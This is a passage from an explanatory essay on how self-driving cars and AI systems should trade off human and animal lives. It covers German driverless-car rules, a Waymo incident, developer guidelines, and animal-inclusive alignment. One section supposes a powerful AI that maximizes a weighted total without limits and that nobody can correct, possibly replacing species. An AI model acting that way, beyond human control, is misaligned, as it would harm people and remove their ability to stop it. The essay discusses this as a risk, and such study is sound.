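- aims to avoid and reduce damage;
- takes account of the importance of the different interests at stake if some damage is unavoidable, with human life having the highest priority;
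- does not weight people by personal features if it can't avoid endangering human lives.

The bill's accident-avoidance clause has no rule about the number of people. The government explained that it preferred a general framework because lawmakers could not settle individual dilemmas in advance without leaving gaps. The clause is also a little weaker than the commission's Rule 7, because it gives top priority to protecting human *life* and doesn't expressly rank preventing a minor human injury above preventing an animal's death.

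The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance most recently amended in May 2026, requires a driverless car to detect road users, bystanders, animals and objects. The car must then predict how they will move, weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected, and brake or swerve accordingly. For these predictions, the ordinance specifies that moving vehicles can slow down by at most ten meters per second every second, but it gives no figure for the value of an animal.

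The guidelines and the law together produce the following order.

| Conflict | Result |
|---|---|
| A person's life or any number of animals | Protect the person |
| Some people or other people | Ignore personal features; the role of numbers is partly unsettled |
| A highly developed animal or simple damage to property | Protect the animal, under the commission's guidelines |
| Some animals or other animals | No specific rule |

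German policy therefore always puts humans before animals, and it disregards personal features when choosing among humans. Whether it also favors saving the greater number of people depends on how broadly one reads the commission's phrase "may be justifiable".

The result for Agarwal's cat and lobsters depends on what "highly developed" means. If the phrase covers cats but not lobsters, a designer could treat the lobsters as property and spare the cat, however many lobsters there were. If it covers both, the guidelines give no answer, and the designer could count the animals, weight them by species or do neither. Property law would not help much, because German law applies many of its property rules to animals, and five live lobsters can cost more than a cat from a shelter.

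### Whether the car sees the animal

In October 2025 a driverless Waymo taxi killed a cat in San Francisco. According to Waymo, the cat darted under the car as it was pulling away. If so, waiting a few seconds would have saved the cat and endangered nobody, so there was no dilemma. Giving cats more weight would have helped only if the car had detected the cat.

Requirements to detect animals, like the one in the German ordinance, may therefore save more animals than any exchange rate between species would. Uncertainty in detection can also protect animals. Suppose a car's software gives a small shape on the road a 98% chance of being a cat and a 2% chance of being a crawling child. If the car can avoid the shape by scraping an empty van at low speed, it should do so for the sake of the possible child, even if its designer gave cats no weight. Animals that software is unlikely to mistake for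 people, such as lobsters, would get little protection this way.

### Instructions for language models

Language models face a much wider range of choices than cars do, and some developers prefer not to write a rule for each one. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave. In *Claude's new constitution*, a post introducing the document, Anthropic says it wants models to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically. It acknowledges that rules make a model more predictable, transparent and testable, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behavior. But it warns that rigid rules may work badly in situations people didn't foresee.

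A table of weights for species would be a mechanical rule of this kind, with the same strengths and weaknesses. A cat would get the same weight whether or not it was called Henry in the question, and anyone could check the arithmetic. But the table would leave out facts such as the chef's plan to cook the lobsters tomorrow, unless its designer had thought to include them. A model that relies on judgment can take such facts into account, though it may also respond to facts that shouldn't matter, as the models in the Apple experiment apparently did.

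A developer could combine the two approaches. One hard constraint might forbid killing a person to save animals, and the model could use its judgment for everything else. This would resemble the German rules, which are firm about people and leave choices between animals mostly open.

In the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to be objective by default and to describe the significant views fairly when people disagree. A model that followed this instruction could explain the case for saving the cat and the case for saving the lobsters without choosing between them. That is reasonable in a conversation, but a robot in a burning restaurant has to decide which to save.

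### The case for including animals

Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is about human intentions and values. In a 2025 paper, Yip Fai Tse, Adrià Moret, Soenke Ziesche and Peter Singer argued that this focus leaves out most of the beings that AI will affect. They proposed giving AI systems at least a basic concern for animal welfare, so that the systems avoid harming animals when doing so doesn't require a significant sacrifice.

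This proposal doesn't always require an exchange rate between species. Suppose a farmer asks an AI to design a ventilation system for a barn, and two designs cost the same and work equally well for people, but one is less likely to fail and suffocate the hens. If hens have any moral weight, the AI should recommend the safer design, and it doesn't need to know how a hen's weight compares with a lobster's.

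A basic concern of this sort helps less when costs are high or when animals' interests conflict. If the safer ventilation costs $10,000 more, someone has to decide whether that is significant, which depends on how much a hen's life is worth. In the trolley case, both options seriously harm an animal, so the principle doesn't determine which to choose.

### The danger of fixed weights

Some people who think about very powerful AI worry that even well-meant moral weights could lead to disaster if a system can reshape the world and looks for whatever arrangement has the highest weighted total. A rescuer chooses among animals already in danger, but such a system could also decide which animals exist.

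Suppose the system has a fixed supply of food, and the food that keeps one cat alive can keep ten lobsters alive. A cat has a weight of 1. If a lobster's weight is 0.099, ten lobsters add up to 0.99, and the system gets the highest total by spending all the food on cats. If a lobster's weight is 0.101, they add up to 1.01, and it should spend everything on lobsters. A difference of 0.002 in one weight determines which species survives. If the system had to choose between rescuing one cat and rescuing a group of lobsters, the same difference would matter only if the group had exactly ten.

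Under the general rule, the system should favor the species with the most weight per unit of food, which tends to benefit very small animals. Ants need so little food that they could easily rank above people, even if each ant had far less weight. About 20 quadrillion ants already exist, or roughly 2.5 million per person. Making weight proportional to the logarithm of the number of connections between neurons barely changes this. If a person has 100 trillion connections and an ant has 100 million, their weights are 14 and 8, and the world's ants together outweigh humanity by about 1.4 million to one.

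A designer could remove the incentive to replace people with ants by making each animal's weight proportional to the resources it needs. Each unit of food would then add the same amount to the total whether it fed ants or people. But how much an animal eats is irrelevant to the reasons for saving its life.

A rule could also give each species a fixed total weight, divided among its members. Ants would then no longer outweigh humans just because there are more of them, but a hundred people would have the same total weight as ten billion, so an AI following the rule would have no reason to prefer the larger population. If resources were scarce, it might prefer the smaller one, because each person could live better.

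Critics of fixed weights therefore suggest that animals should count only to the extent that people care about them. The system would protect cats because people love cats, and it could not put ants ahead of humanity unless people wanted it to. This is much safer for people, but an animal that nobody likes or notices would count for almost nothing, however much it suffers. If people did not care about lobsters being boiled alive, the system would give the lobsters' suffering no weight, and it could not treat people's indifference as a mistake.

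The warning is persuasive about a system that maximizes a total without limits and that nobody can correct, but it is a much weaker argument against giving animals any weight. The disaster with the cats and lobsters comes from searching every possible arrangement for the highest total, and a similar search could go wrong even if only humans had weight. A rescue robot that can only carry a tank or a cat out of a building can't replace humanity with ants. For more powerful systems, limiting what they may do and giving people a reliable way to stop them seem more important than getting a lobster's weight exactly right.

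### Leaving the choice to people

A third view is that an AI should present the trade-off and let people decide. The German ethics commission had some sympathy with this view where human lives are at stake. It imagined a car on a mountain road that comes upon children playing. A human driver could choose to drive off the cliff rather than risk the children's lives. If the software decides, a programmer has in effect made that choice for the driver, and the commission worried that people would lose control over the most serious decisions of their lives.

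German law requires each driverless car to have a human supervisor, who may work remotely. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic law, for example by crossing a solid line to pass an obstacle, it must put itself in a safe state and suggest a maneuver for the supervisor to approve. Under the 2021 bill, the car must not carry out a supervisor's maneuver if it would endanger people. The bill has no such rule for animals.

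Referring decisions to a human supervisor works for a car that has stopped behind an obstacle but not for one that is about to crash, because the supervisor has no time to answer. The number of decisions is less of a problem than it might seem. If an AI referred a million choices a year to people and each took one minute, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight full-time employees. A billion choices would take about 8,000 employees.

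The way an AI presents a trade-off can also affect the answer. "One cat or five lobsters" suggests a head count, while "a pet or some seafood" omits the numbers and describes the animals by their role in human life. An AI that reported expected welfare would have to use weights to calculate it, so people may make the final decision but still rely on weights they haven't seen.

People can decide how a machine should act in an emergency only in advance, by choosing the rule it follows. Citizens' panels like the ones Birch recommends could consider whether cars should brake for cats or whether a rescue robot should ever choose lobsters over a pet. The panels would face the same uncertainty as a designer, but the public would have more reason to accept the result.

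### One table in millions of decisions

Human drivers disagree about animals, so they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose a million drivers each have to choose whether to save a cat or five lobsters, and 60% choose correctly. They make 400,000 mistakes. If one designer with a 60% chance of being right makes the choice for every car, the expected number of mistakes is the same, but the actual number is either zero or a million.

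A single table can also turn tiny errors into large ones. Suppose each insect has a moral weight of 0.0001, with a human at 1, and an average car journey kills four insects. The total for each journey is 0.0004, which software that rounds to three decimal places records as zero. Over a million journeys, it would leave out insects with the combined moral weight of 400 people. But if 0.0001 is far too high, software that doesn't round could keep cars off the road for no good reason.

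People would also adapt to a rule they could predict, which they cannot do with one driver's choice in an emergency. If cars always swerved away from groups, pedestrians might walk together for safety, and those with nobody to walk with would bear more of the risk. An owner who knew that cars protected dogs more reliably than cats might keep the cat indoors.

The great advantage of a common table is that people can find and correct its mistakes. Nobody could have inspected the weights the truck driver in Ithaca used, and changing his mind would not have changed anyone else's. The German commission wanted an independent public body to collect the lessons of accidents, and wanted the guidance for programming cars to be public and independently reviewed. If new experiments showed that lobsters were much more likely to feel pain than people had thought, one update could change how every machine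 treated them.
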